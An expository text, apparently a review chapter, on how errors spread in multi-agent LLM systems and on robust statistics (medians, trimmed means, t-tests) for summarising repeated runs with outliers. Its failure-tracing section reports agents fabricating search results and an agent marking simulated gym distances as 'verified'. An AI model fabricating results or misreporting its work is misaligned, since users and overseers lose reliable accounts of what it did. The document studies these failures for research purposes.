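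Training a separate model for each business, using only that business's costs, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need feedback on the costs of the whole chain. But in the successful version whose results they report, the reward for each decision was also based on the agent's own later costs. The clearer difference is that the successful version trained one model on all four positions. An agent trained only as a wholesaler gets no training on how its orders look to a distributor, and its three partners' behaviour also changes during training.

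### Tracing an error to its origin

Agents in most multi-agent systems exchange messages as text, so tracing an error between them requires reading the transcript. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did this for 95 failed runs of six systems, mostly on research questions that required web searches or calculations. For each run, they recorded the *origin*, the earliest error that led to the failure, and the *symptom*, the point where the system gave its bad final output or stopped.

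Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it. Across all 95 runs, agents reused the error a median of five times before the symptom appeared. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the error started a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, though in one run the gap was 126 steps.

About 42% of the errors were poor decisions by an agent that had the information it needed. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a search result for a search that never took place. Only 11% were misread or ignored observations, but these took longest to surface, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications. One of the systems, CaptainAgent, has a manager that assembles a team of specialists for each question. In a fifth of its failed runs, the manager gave the team a garbled or different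 question, so the answer would have been wrong even if the specialists had made no mistakes.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent mentioned it but did not act on it. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

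In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. The usual response was to retry or make a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. An orchestrator, an agent that directs the others, might notice that the team was stuck in a loop and choose a different action. But it kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

These figures probably exaggerate how rarely agents repair errors, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run in which an agent fixed an early mistake would probably have succeeded. The runs also weren't repeated, so we can't tell how many of the errors were one-off. A language model did the annotation, and no human checked its consistency. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step it marked as the error's origin was within one step of the mistake that human annotators had called decisive. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than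 the human annotators did, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

Some apparent agent errors were infrastructure faults. In 26 of 58 runs of another system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

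Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented numbers to show how much repair matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never repair errors, about 11% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If agents have a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 64% are still going, even though errors occur at the same rate.

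### The same agents in a different order

Runs of the same system can also differ in which agent acts when. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared every pair of runs of the same system. On average, two runs shared 86% of the links between agents that appeared in either one. The order of the calls was less stable. The longest series of calls that occurred in the same order in both runs, not necessarily consecutively, averaged 65% of the length of the longer run.

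An agent that acts before a correction arrives will work from the old information, so changing the order in which agents act can change the result. Designers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order. In a travel-planning system whose agents took fixed turns, both measures were 100%. But a fixed order doesn't stop errors from spreading. If the first agent invents a hotel, the others will still receive that false information, in the same order every time.

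The design seemed to affect the order of calls more than the choice of model did. Ma and colleagues ran three designs on the same tasks with different underlying models. The similarity in call order between models averaged 0.97 for CRAG, which looks up information and checks its relevance, but only 0.47 for Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan and revises it after each step. CRAG's figure is doubtful because the paper elsewhere lists it among the systems with low similarity. CRAG was also right more often (70.6% against 48.3%), but it was built for looking things up, which these tasks required.

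About 75% of the failures in these experiments were silent, meaning the system finished normally but returned a wrong or unusable answer. Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when a component fails, but an agent that receives a plausible but false sentence gets no warning.

### When interaction corrects errors and when it magnifies them

Researchers can measure how much an agent shrinks or amplifies an error by running the same question twice, once with a false statement inserted. They then compare the change in the agent's output with the change in its input. If each of three agents in a row passes on half of the change it receives, one-eighth of the original change remains at the end. If each agent makes the change 20% larger, the final change is 1.2³, or about 1.7, times the original.

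Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, applied a more detailed version of this calculation, with several types of error, to six ways of connecting agents. They measured each agent's response separately and used the results to predict how sensitive the whole system would be. The correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that didn't model the individual agents. The spread of an error therefore seems to depend on fairly stable patterns in how the agents respond and on how the designer connects them, even if the error is a fluke. However, their measure of change can't exceed 1, while orders in the Beer Game have no upper limit.

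Errors spread most easily when agents pass on work unchecked, and calling one agent a reviewer may not help. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a false statement planted in the first agent's instructions reached every agent in five of six frameworks, including some with reviewers.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared the majority answer at the start of a debate with the final answer. The group started wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of debates, went from wrong to right in 20.7%, and went from right to wrong in 3.6%. Pitre and colleagues stress how often wrong majorities survived, but discussion also corrected far more groups than it misled. On ethics questions, however, more groups went from right to wrong (12.3%) than from wrong to right (3.3%).

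Of 500 debates that succeeded, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were as frequent as in failed debates. The main difference was that, after an error, agents in the failed debates often agreed too early, typically just after first seeing each other's answers, and then ignored corrections.

Access to outside evidence helped more than extra agents did. When Pitre and colleagues let agents look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of factual questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven produced no significant improvement. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority.

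A second route for information can protect a system in a similar way. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or corrupted messages in 15,882 runs. A flat design, in which agents could get the same evidence by another path, succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% for designs that passed work down a line or through a hierarchy. This advantage appeared almost entirely when the fault hit the final hand-over of evidence. When it hit an earlier request or observation, the designs differed by less than one percentage point. These were infrastructure faults, and a second path is less useful against a reasoning error if both paths carry the same false belief.

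Checking can also cause failures. In some Plan-and-Execute runs in *MAESTRO*, one agent found the correct answer, but the agent that revises the plan kept rejecting it until the run timed out.

Delay makes errors harder to correct because agents keep acting before they see the results. An agent in a debate can respond to a mistake in the next round, but an agent in the Beer Game places three more orders before the goods from the first one arrive. Long and colleagues left this delay in place and had a central agent tell all four businesses what customers were buying that week. The factory could then see that customers still wanted 8 cases, however many the distributor ordered. Average costs fell by about 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick.

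## How far can one failed run move an average?

One failed run among n shifts the average by 1/n of the gap between its score and the average of the other runs. In a small experiment, this shift can reverse the ranking of two designs, and a standard significance test may not show which ranking is right.

Suppose designs A and B each attempt the same task ten times, and higher scores are better. Design A scores 98, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 101, 102 and 0. Design B scores close to 95 every time. Nine of A's ten runs beat every run of B, but the zero lowers A's mean from 100 to 90, so B ranks first by mean.

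A *t-test* checks whether chance could explain such a gap. It divides the difference between the two means by the standard error of that difference to get t. The *p-value* is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the two designs had the same true mean. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A's standard deviation is about 31.7 and its standard error about 10, so t is 5/10 = 0.5 and p is about 0.63. The difference is not significant, although the two sets of scores look very different. If B's standard deviation is 1, removing the zero would change t to about 9 in A's favour.

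### The arithmetic of one outlier

Call the failed score x, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the other n − 1 runs. All n scores add up to (n − 1)m + x, and dividing by n gives

new mean = m + (x − m)/n.

For the standard deviation, start with the squared distances of the other runs from their own mean, which add up to (n − 2)s². Adding the failed run and moving the mean increases that total by (x − m)²(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives

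new standard deviation = √[(n − 2)s²/(n − 1) + (x − m)²/n].

For design A, the first term is 1.8 and the second is 1,000, so almost all of the standard deviation comes from one run.

When the failed run's score x is far from the mean m of the other runs, the spread among those other runs adds little to the standard deviation, which is then about |x − m|/√n for n runs. The standard error is about |x − m|/n, which is also the distance the mean has moved. An extreme run therefore shifts the mean by about one standard error, however extreme it is. If A's tenth run had scored −1,000,000, A's mean would be −99,910 and its standard error about 100,010. In a comparison with B, t would still be only about 1, with a p-value of about 0.34.

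In *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, Wisler (2026) derives the same limit for one-sample and paired t-tests. As an outlier grows, t approaches 1, so a large enough outlier makes the result non-significant, however strong the rest of the evidence is.

Wisler mainly studies the opposite error, in which an outlier makes a non-significant difference significant. In simulations, an outlier at least two standard deviations from the other values could cause this only in samples of 15 or more, and only if the difference was already close to significant. Wisler found no clear case in 50 real sets of paired measurements. In one set, an extreme value lowered the p-value from 0.068 to 0.039, but Wisler doesn't count it because a milder value would have done the same. One bad run is thus fairly unlikely to produce a false winner in a t-test, though it can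 easily hide a real difference. Ranking systems by their means gives no such protection against false winners.

### Which design is really better?

The answer depends on how often A fails. If a failed run scores 0 and the others average 100, A's true mean is 100(1 − p), where p is its failure rate. That beats 95 only if p is below 5%. More generally, if good runs average G, failed runs average F and the rival design averages C, the two designs are equal when

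p = (G − C)/(G − F).

A worse failure lowers this break-even rate. If A's failed runs scored −900 instead of 0, A would be the better design only if it failed in fewer than 1 run in 200.

Ten runs can't establish whether the failure rate is below 5%. With one failure in ten, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 45%. At the lower end, ten runs would contain a failure only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end they would contain at most one failure only 2.5% of the time. A's true mean could therefore be anywhere from about 55 to 99.7.

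If the true failure rate is 10%, B is the better design, and exactly one run in ten fails 39% of the time. At a rate of 5%, the designs are equal, and the chance of exactly one failure is 32%. At 2%, A is better, and the chance is 17%. The ten scores fit a true rate of 10% best, but not by much.

### Failures that a small sample misses

Suppose A really does fail in one run out of ten, so its true mean is 90 and B is the better design. A researcher who runs A only five times will see one of these results, ignoring the small differences between good runs:

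| Failures in five runs | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 80 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 60 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 40 or less |

Most five-run experiments overestimate A's true average of 90 by 10 points, and the rest underestimate it by at least 10. These errors average out over many experiments, but a researcher usually runs only one.

An experiment that misses the failed run also produces a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The first five scores in A's list have a mean of 99 and a 95% confidence interval of 97.8 to 100.2, which excludes the true mean of 90. In a t-test on those five runs, A would come out significantly better than B. Wisler's reassuring result doesn't apply here because it concerns outliers in the data, and this error arises because the outlier wasn't sampled.

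Both errors remain common with ten runs. If A fails 2% of the time, it is the better design, but 18% of ten-run experiments will contain a failure and rank B first. If A fails 8% of the time, B is better, but 43% of experiments will contain no failure and rank A first.

Picking the best of several designs makes an inflated result more likely. Suppose a team tests five designs that each fail in one run out of ten, and runs each design five times. The chance that at least one design has no failures is about 99%. If the team publishes the design with the best average, that average will almost certainly be too high because none of the five runs happened to fail.

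### One stalled run in 116

Drammeh's incident-response study, which ran a single-agent and a three-agent system 116 times each, provides real data for checking these formulas. Without the run that stalled for 4,009 seconds, the single-agent runs averaged 41.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 17.31 seconds.

The stalled run was 3,967 seconds slower than the average of the others, so it should raise the mean by 3,967/116 = 34.2 seconds, to 75.8. The second formula gives a standard deviation of 368.8 seconds, which matches the reported 368.80. Drammeh reports a "variance ratio" of 21.3 between the single-agent and three-agent systems, but 21.3 is the ratio of their standard deviations, and the ratio of their variances is about 453.

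The three-agent system averaged 40.31 seconds, which is 47% faster than the single agent with the stalled run included and only 3% faster without it. Even the larger gap is only about one standard error, as expected from the arithmetic. Drammeh left the stalled run out of the main results and concluded that the two systems were about equally fast, which is a sensible reading of the other 231 runs.

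The paper's claim that the three-agent system tolerates faults better is much weaker, because even if both systems were equally prone to stalling, a single stall would occur in the single-agent system half the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the stall rate overlap almost completely, at 0.02% to 4.7% for the single agent and 0 to 3.1% for the three agents. A significant difference at the usual threshold would require at least six stalls, all in the single-agent system.

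The number of calls slightly strengthens Drammeh's case. The three-agent system made three calls per run, so if every call carried the same risk, it had three times as many chances to stall as the single agent. The probability that the only stall would occur in the single agent by chance is then one in four, which is still far too high to support the claim.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Drammeh suggests that the coordinating program can continue with partial results when one agent fails. But the second agent needs the first one's diagnosis, and the third needs the second one's plan, so a stall in the first call would leave the others with nothing to work on.

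If the model software locked up, as Drammeh suspects, the stall was an infrastructure fault and is little evidence about either design. But a small model that kept repeating itself could also produce a very long run, and the run time alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### When the score limits the damage

Drammeh also graded each recommendation from 0 to 1, and the single agent averaged 0.403 without the stalled run. If the stalled run had received a 0, the average score would have fallen by less than 0.004, whereas the same run raised the average time by 82%.

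Success rates are also bounded, so one of n runs can move them by at most 1/n. The limit is 10 percentage points with ten runs, but only 0.2 points on a set of 500 tasks with one attempt each. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of up to 6 points between repeats of such a set. A gap that large means at least 30 tasks changed outcome, so one collapse can't explain it. On a single task with few repeats, even a bounded score can change a lot. *SaaS-Bench* gives each model three runs per task, so one zero can lower a task's average by up to a third of the maximum score.

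An open-ended score isn't always so sensitive. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured the cost of coding agents built on eight models, with four runs per problem. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If three runs cost $1 and the fourth costs $2, the average is $1.25, a noticeable but not ruinous error. The most expensive problems also varied most between runs, so both their high cost and their variability increase their influence on the average cost of the whole set.

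Some scores have an upper limit but no lower one, so one very bad run can outweigh many good ones. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked coding agents to use images to estimate the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate their distances. They scored the estimates by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time, and has no lower limit. If 999 runs score 0.6 and one scores −1,000, the average of all 1,000 is about −0.4.

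Leaving out very poor runs doesn't make the rest consistent. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the instructions, time limit, model and other settings in more than 18,000 runs across four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, meaning runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

### Two bankruptcies in five runs

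In business simulations, failures can be frequent enough that the average describes neither the good runs nor the bad ones. In *AhaBench*, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had to run a vending machine, and a run ended early if losses reached $500. The model recovered in three runs and went bankrupt in two. It repeatedly tried to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots, and it found a workable way to stock the machine only in the three runs where it recovered.

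If the bankrupt runs each lost $500, the three others must have earned about $1,158 on average for the mean profit to be $495. One more bankruptcy would have cut the mean to about $163, and one fewer would have raised it to about $827. Either way, the model would have stayed well behind Kimi K2.6, which earned $1,972 on average.

*AhaBench* also reports a time-averaged profit, which is the mean of the agent's cumulative profit at the end of each of the 365 days. For the same five runs, it was −$10. This measure includes the months spent at a loss, even when a late recovery makes the final profit positive, so the sign of the result depends on which measure is used.

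A harder version of the simulation adds refunds, phishing emails and machine faults. There GLM 5.1 earned $2,884 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 earned $2,834, but their 95% confidence intervals were very different:

| Model | Mean profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | $2,884 | $2,436 to $3,332 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,834 | $824 to $4,844 |

The standard error of the $50 difference is about $740, so these results don't establish which of the two models earns more. Claude's interval implies a standard deviation of about $1,620. Four runs that each earned about $3,560 and one that lost about $60 would produce this mean and interval, but so would five results spread more evenly.

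A simulation's rules also determine how much money a failed run can lose. DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking lost an average of $499 in the ordinary setting, where bankruptcy capped losses at about $500. With a larger starting balance, it lost $9,146. This failure was systematic, but a larger starting balance would also let a one-off collapse lower an average further.

### A ranking that mostly survives

Rankings can be fairly stable despite frequent losses if the systems differ enough. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run an online trading business for 30 simulated days, with ten runs per model in the same simulated market. The score was the business's final net worth, with unsold stock counted at a discount. Although 51% of all runs lost money, the models' average scores ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

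Pan and colleagues tested whether a few unusual runs had determined the ranking. They randomly split each model's ten runs into two halves, ranked the models in each half, and repeated this 50,000 times. The average *Spearman rank correlation* between the halves was 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With 15 models, this means a model's rank typically differed by about two places between halves. The same three models came top in both halves in 98.7% of the splits.

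The order within the top three is much less certain:

| Model | Mean net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that kept the starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 10 of 10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's one losing run lowered its average by at least $12,000. The model still came first, but its $19,621 lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less than the standard error of $25,821. The gap between third and fourth place is 2.7 standard errors, which explains why the top three are so stable as a group. Someone who couldn't afford to lose the starting capital might reasonably prefer the second- or third-place model.

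Pan and colleagues also estimated the *reliability* of the averages, meaning the share of their variance that comes from lasting differences between models. If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

kr/[1 + (k − 1)r].

Reliability was 0.626 for one run, which gives 0.893 for five and 0.944 for ten. These figures apply only to the one simulated market, since the researchers didn't test whether the ranking holds in others.

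The high reliability also depends on the large differences between the models. Designs that use the same model with different roles or communication rules may be much closer in ability. If 15 designs differed by only a quarter as much as these models did, with the same run-to-run variation, the reliability of a ten-run average would fall from 0.944 to about 0.51, and nearly half of the variation in their average scores would be noise.

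## Do medians and trimmed means give a better summary?

When a few runs fail badly, a median or a trimmed mean usually describes a typical run better than the mean does, but it can also hide how much those failures matter and rank the worse design first. Design A from the ten-run example scored 98, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 101, 102 and 0. Its mean is 90, below design B's 95, but its median is 100 and its 10% trimmed mean, which leaves out the best and worst runs, is 99.75. Ranking the designs by either of these instead of the mean puts A ahead of B.

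### Breakdown point and influence

The *breakdown point* of a summary is the smallest share of bad values that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad run can move a mean that far, so the mean of ten runs has a breakdown point of 10%. The median of ten runs is halfway between the fifth and sixth ranked scores. Four bad runs leave both of those scores good, but five can make one of them bad, so the median's breakdown point is 50%.

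*Influence* measures how far a summary moves when a researcher adds one run with a given score. Adding the zero to A's nine good runs lowers the mean by 10 points and doesn't change the median. A far worse score would lower the mean much further but still leave the median at 100. A robust statistic has limited influence, so beyond some point a worse failure doesn't move it any further.

### Six alternatives to the mean

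The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores. The other five alternatives use more of the data. For the first two, sort the n scores from x₁, the lowest, to xₙ, the highest, and choose a number g to treat as extreme at each end. The *trimmed mean* drops those scores and averages the rest:

(x_(g+1) + … + x_(n−g)) / (n − 2g).

The *winsorized mean* still averages n values, but first replaces the g lowest scores with the next lowest, x_(g+1), and the g highest with the next highest, x_(n−g). With 10% replaced at each end, A's zero becomes 98 and its 102 becomes 101, so its winsorized mean is 99.7.

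The *interquartile mean* is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the scores from each end. Ten runs can't lose two and a half runs at each end, and some software rounds down to two. Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *KernelGenBench*, a test of how well AI systems write low-level code for accelerator chips, avoid the rounding with this formula:

IQM = 2 ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 0.25 to u = 0.75,

where Q(u) is the score below which a share u of the data lies. In practice, the third-lowest and third-highest of ten scores each count half. A's interquartile mean is 99.9.

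The *Huber estimator*, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, limits how far any run can pull. It is the value μ that solves

ψ(x₁ − μ) + … + ψ(xₙ − μ) = 0,

where ψ(r) equals r if r lies between −c and c, and otherwise equals −c or c, whichever is nearer. With c = 2, the failed run counts as if it were only 2 points below the centre, and the estimate for A is 99.75. Researchers usually set c to about 1.345 times a robust estimate of the standard deviation, which for A is also about 2.

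*Median-of-means* splits the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Pairing A's runs in the order listed gives averages of 98, 99.5, 100.5, 101 and 51, and their median is 99.5. A different grouping can give a slightly different answer. With two groups of five, the result is the ordinary mean, 90.

| Summary | Design A | Bad runs that can break it, out of ten | Efficiency |
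|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% winsorized mean | 99.7 | 2 | 97% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 99.75 | 2 | 94% |
| Interquartile mean | 99.9 | 3 | 84% |
| Median-of-means, five pairs | 99.5 | 3 | 70% |
| Huber estimator | 99.75 | 5 | 95% |
| Median | 100 | 5 | 64% |

*Efficiency* is a summary's precision relative to the mean when scores follow a bell curve. The median's efficiency is 64%, so the median of 100 runs is about as precise as the mean of 64. These figures are for large samples, except the one for median-of-means.

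The mean loses this advantage quickly when some runs are more erratic than others. Suppose nine runs in ten come from a bell curve and the tenth comes from one with the same centre but three times the standard deviation. The mean and the median are then equally precise, and the 10% trimmed mean has about 28% lower variance than either. This standard argument for trimming assumes that the erratic runs are as likely to be too high as too low.

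### The typical run and the expected result

Reasoning failures rarely have that symmetry. A failed run usually scores lower or costs more than a good one, and no runs deviate as far in the other direction to offset it. Trimming then changes the estimand from the expected result to something closer to a typical run's result.

Suppose A really does fail in one run out of ten, so that its expected score is 90 and B is better on average. This table gives the chance that an experiment will rank B first, with ties counted as half:

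| Summary | Ten runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65% | 96% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| Median | 0.2% | almost 0% |

More runs make the mean more likely to rank the systems correctly, but the median less likely to do so. Over many ten-run experiments, the trimmed mean would average about 95.6, which is neither the expected score nor the score of a typical run, because trimming removes one failure from a sample but leaves a second one in.

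The median is easier to defend when there are few runs. With ten runs, the mean typically misses the true value of 90 by about 9.5 points, and the median misses it by 10. But the median's error almost always favours A, and adding runs doesn't reduce it.

The right summary depends on what happens after a failure. If users can recognise a failed run and repeat it, A needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts per usable result, and those results score about 100. A is then the better design unless repeats are expensive. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt improved ordinary reasoning may also prefer the median, provided the failure rate is reported with it. If nobody can undo the damage, the mean is the right summary, as it was for the supply-chain budget.

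Trimming also works badly when failures are common. If a system fails in 40% of its runs, the median of five runs will be a failed run 32% of the time. In *E-Commerce Bench*, two of GPT-5.5's five shops went bankrupt, so the median is the worst of the three surviving shops, and one more bankruptcy would have made it a bankrupt shop. In business simulations, a few very successful runs can dominate the mean, and symmetric trimming removes those too, along with much of the profit the system earned.

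### Success-or-failure scores

Medians and trimmed means are of little use when each run either succeeds or fails. With nine successes in ten runs, the mean is 0.9, while the median and the 10% trimmed mean are both 1. The median is 1 for anything from six to ten successes, so it can't distinguish a system that succeeds in six runs from one that succeeds in all ten.

The trimmed mean distorts the scale of pass/fail scores. Dropping the highest and lowest of ten scores removes one success and one failure, so if s runs succeed, where s is between one and nine, the trimmed mean is (s − 1)/8. Nine successes become 100%, eight become 87.5% and five stay at 50%. The ordinary success rate is the better choice for these scores, because a single failure can lower it by at most 10 points even without trimming.

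### From Atari games to performance profiles

AI researchers began using medians to limit the effect of extreme *tasks*, which is a different problem from extreme runs. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested five learning methods on 55 Atari games, with 30 trials of each method on each game. The games score points on very different scales, so the researchers compared each result with simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random.

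In the game Zaxxon, the best baseline scored only 2 points, while a method called LSH averaged 3,365. LSH's normalised score was therefore well over 1,000, which added more than 20 to its average across the 55 games. That average made LSH look far better than the other methods, but the median across games did not. In game-by-game significance tests, LSH beat the simplest method in 18 games and lost to it in 34.

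Ignoring Zaxxon does little harm here, because its enormous score came from a badly suited scale. A bankrupt business or a flooded warehouse is a real loss, so the Zaxxon case doesn't justify ignoring one-off failures. Bellemare and colleagues considered the full distribution of scores more accurate than the average or the median, and they plotted the share of games on which each method reached a given score or better.

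By 2021, reinforcement-learning researchers were comparing methods by their mean or median score across a set of games, often from a handful of runs and without any measure of uncertainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues objected that a median across tasks doesn't change even if a method scores zero on nearly half of them. They recommended the interquartile mean as a compromise, since it ignores extreme scores but is more precise than the median.

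Their interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks before trimming, so it does not specifically remove unlucky runs. Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks five times each. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 25 of the 100 runs. If the system always scores zero on four of the tasks, those tasks account for 20 of the 25 dropped runs, and one-off failures on other tasks could account for the other five. The summary would then leave out both the systematic failures and the one-off ones.

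Agarwal and colleagues also recommended *performance profiles*, which develop the plots from the Atari work. For each possible score τ, the profile shows

F(τ) = the share of runs that score above τ,

averaged over tasks. Design A's profile is at 90% for every τ from 0 up to almost 98 and then falls to zero by 102. B's is at 100% until just below 95 and then drops steeply. The curves cross, so neither design is better at every threshold. If scores can't be negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, 90 for A and 95 for B, and the curve passes 50% at the median. One plot therefore contains both rankings and shows why they differ.

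*Probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one design beats a random run of another on the same task, again averaged over tasks. For A against B it is 90%, since nine of A's ten runs beat every run of B. The measure is useful to someone choosing a design for a single attempt, but it counts a loss by one point the same as a loss by a million.

The *optimality gap* does reflect how bad the failures are, because it is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 95, A's gap is 95/10 = 9.5 points, and B's is less than 1 if its scores have a standard deviation of 1. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), which adopted these methods early, instead describes the gap as the proportion of runs that miss the target. That proportion would be 10% for A whether its failed run scored 0 or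 94.

All this work was on reinforcement learning, where each run trains a new agent, while repeated language-model runs usually start from the same trained model. The formulas still apply, but the advice about how many runs to use may not.

Language-model benchmarks now use the same tools. Zang and colleagues report the *geometric mean* of the generated code's speedup in their main tables, with the median and interquartile mean as extra summaries. These extra summaries are calculated across operators (individual mathematical routines), not across repeated runs. The geometric mean multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root. If one routine runs at half speed and another at double speed, the geometric mean is 1 and the ordinary mean is 1.25. The geometric mean suits ratios, but it is still vulnerable to a collapse because a single zero makes it zero.

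Zang and colleagues avoid that problem by calculating speed only for routines that the system wrote correctly. AutoKernel with the model Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall speed, 1.02 times that of the reference code, but it solved only 47% of the routines. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 87%, and its routines ran at 0.78 times the reference speed. Zang and colleagues warn against ranking systems on speed alone, since each figure covers a different set of routines.

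### When a bad score carries no information

Trimming is much easier to defend when the bad value is a measurement error. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that grade other models' answers. These panels usually average their judges' scores. If a judge's reply is garbled, the software may record a zero that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. With scores of 4, 4 and a false 0, the average is 2.67 and the median is 4.

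They describe this with Huber's *contamination model*. Each judge gives a reasonable score with probability 1 − α and a score from some arbitrary source with probability α. If the true score is y and the arbitrary scores average q, the panel's average is off by

α(q − y),

and adding more judges with the same α doesn't reduce this error. The paper concludes that the error has no upper limit. That is true if a faulty reply can produce any number at all, but software can reject scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, a 3.4% rate of false scores could then shift the average by at most 0.17 points.

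Real failure rates varied widely. Across 13 judges, the software failed to extract a score from 0.6% of replies on one set of answers and 3.4% on another. For the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, it failed on 33% of replies in a multilingual part of the second set.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the *geometric median*. Each judge scores several qualities of an answer, so its scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. For a single quality, it is the ordinary median. Using it can reduce the influence of a judge whose scores are each possible but unusual in combination, such as 0 and 5 when the others give about 2.5 for both.

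When the researchers replaced some judges' scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest marks, the new method's error was about 19% lower than averaging's for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew by orders of magnitude when they inserted numbers from a distribution so extreme that it has no mean, though a simple range check would probably catch such numbers. Both tests used deliberately corrupted scores. When judges were merely imprecise, averaging was better, as expected from the efficiency figures.

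The method also needs most judges to be reliable on any given answer. If two of three make the same mistake, the median is wrong too. Judges often went wrong on the same answers, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. By a formula in the paper, N judges with correlation γ are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)γ] independent ones, so three judges at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5.

Acharya and colleagues rejected two of the other alternatives, median-of-means and the trimmed mean. Median-of-means has little use in panels of five or fewer, because groups of one just give the median and larger groups leave too few averages to compare. They rejected the trimmed mean because it requires guessing the contamination rate. Unlike the classical version, their trimmed mean drops the values farthest from the mean, on whichever side they lie. Applied to design A at 10%, it would remove only the zero and give 100, so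 a report of a "trimmed mean" should specify the method.

Scores from a panel of judges and scores from repeated runs can need different summaries even when the numbers are identical. A panel estimates the quality of one answer, and a zero that a judge gives by mistake is no evidence of that quality. Repeated runs estimate how a system behaves, so the summary should reflect any zero the system earned by failing.

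### One experiment, three summaries

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) show in *Is Capability a Liability?* how much the choice of summary can matter. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, each as a base model and after *post-training*, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They gave each model the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics and had it continue each series ten times. At some point in each epidemic, a public-health measure made cases fall. They scored each set of ten forecasts by its distance from the true outcome 210 steps ahead, a score with no upper limit.

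This table gives the error after post-training divided by the error before it, so a ratio above 1 means forecasts got worse. The last column shows a comparison set in which the numbers grew steadily and never crashed.

| Summary of the errors | 70B, epidemics | 405B, epidemics | 70B, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10³⁴ | 1.16 |
| Ratio of 10% trimmed means | 360 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.20 |
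| Ratio of medians | 1.19 | 33.9 | 1.21 |
| Series more than ten times worse | 41% | 63% | 0% |

Post-training increased the 70B model's forecast error more than tenfold on 41 of the 100 epidemics, but the medians show only a slight worsening. The mean overstates the harm, because a few forecasts that continued the exponential growth produced errors so large that the average has no practical meaning.

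Merrill and colleagues used the trimmed mean for their main result because it removes the most extreme forecasts but still reflects some of the failures. This only partly solves the problem, because ten percent trimming drops the ten worst of 100 series, and far more than ten went badly wrong. For the larger model after post-training, the trimmed mean error was still 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases, millions of times the population of the Earth.

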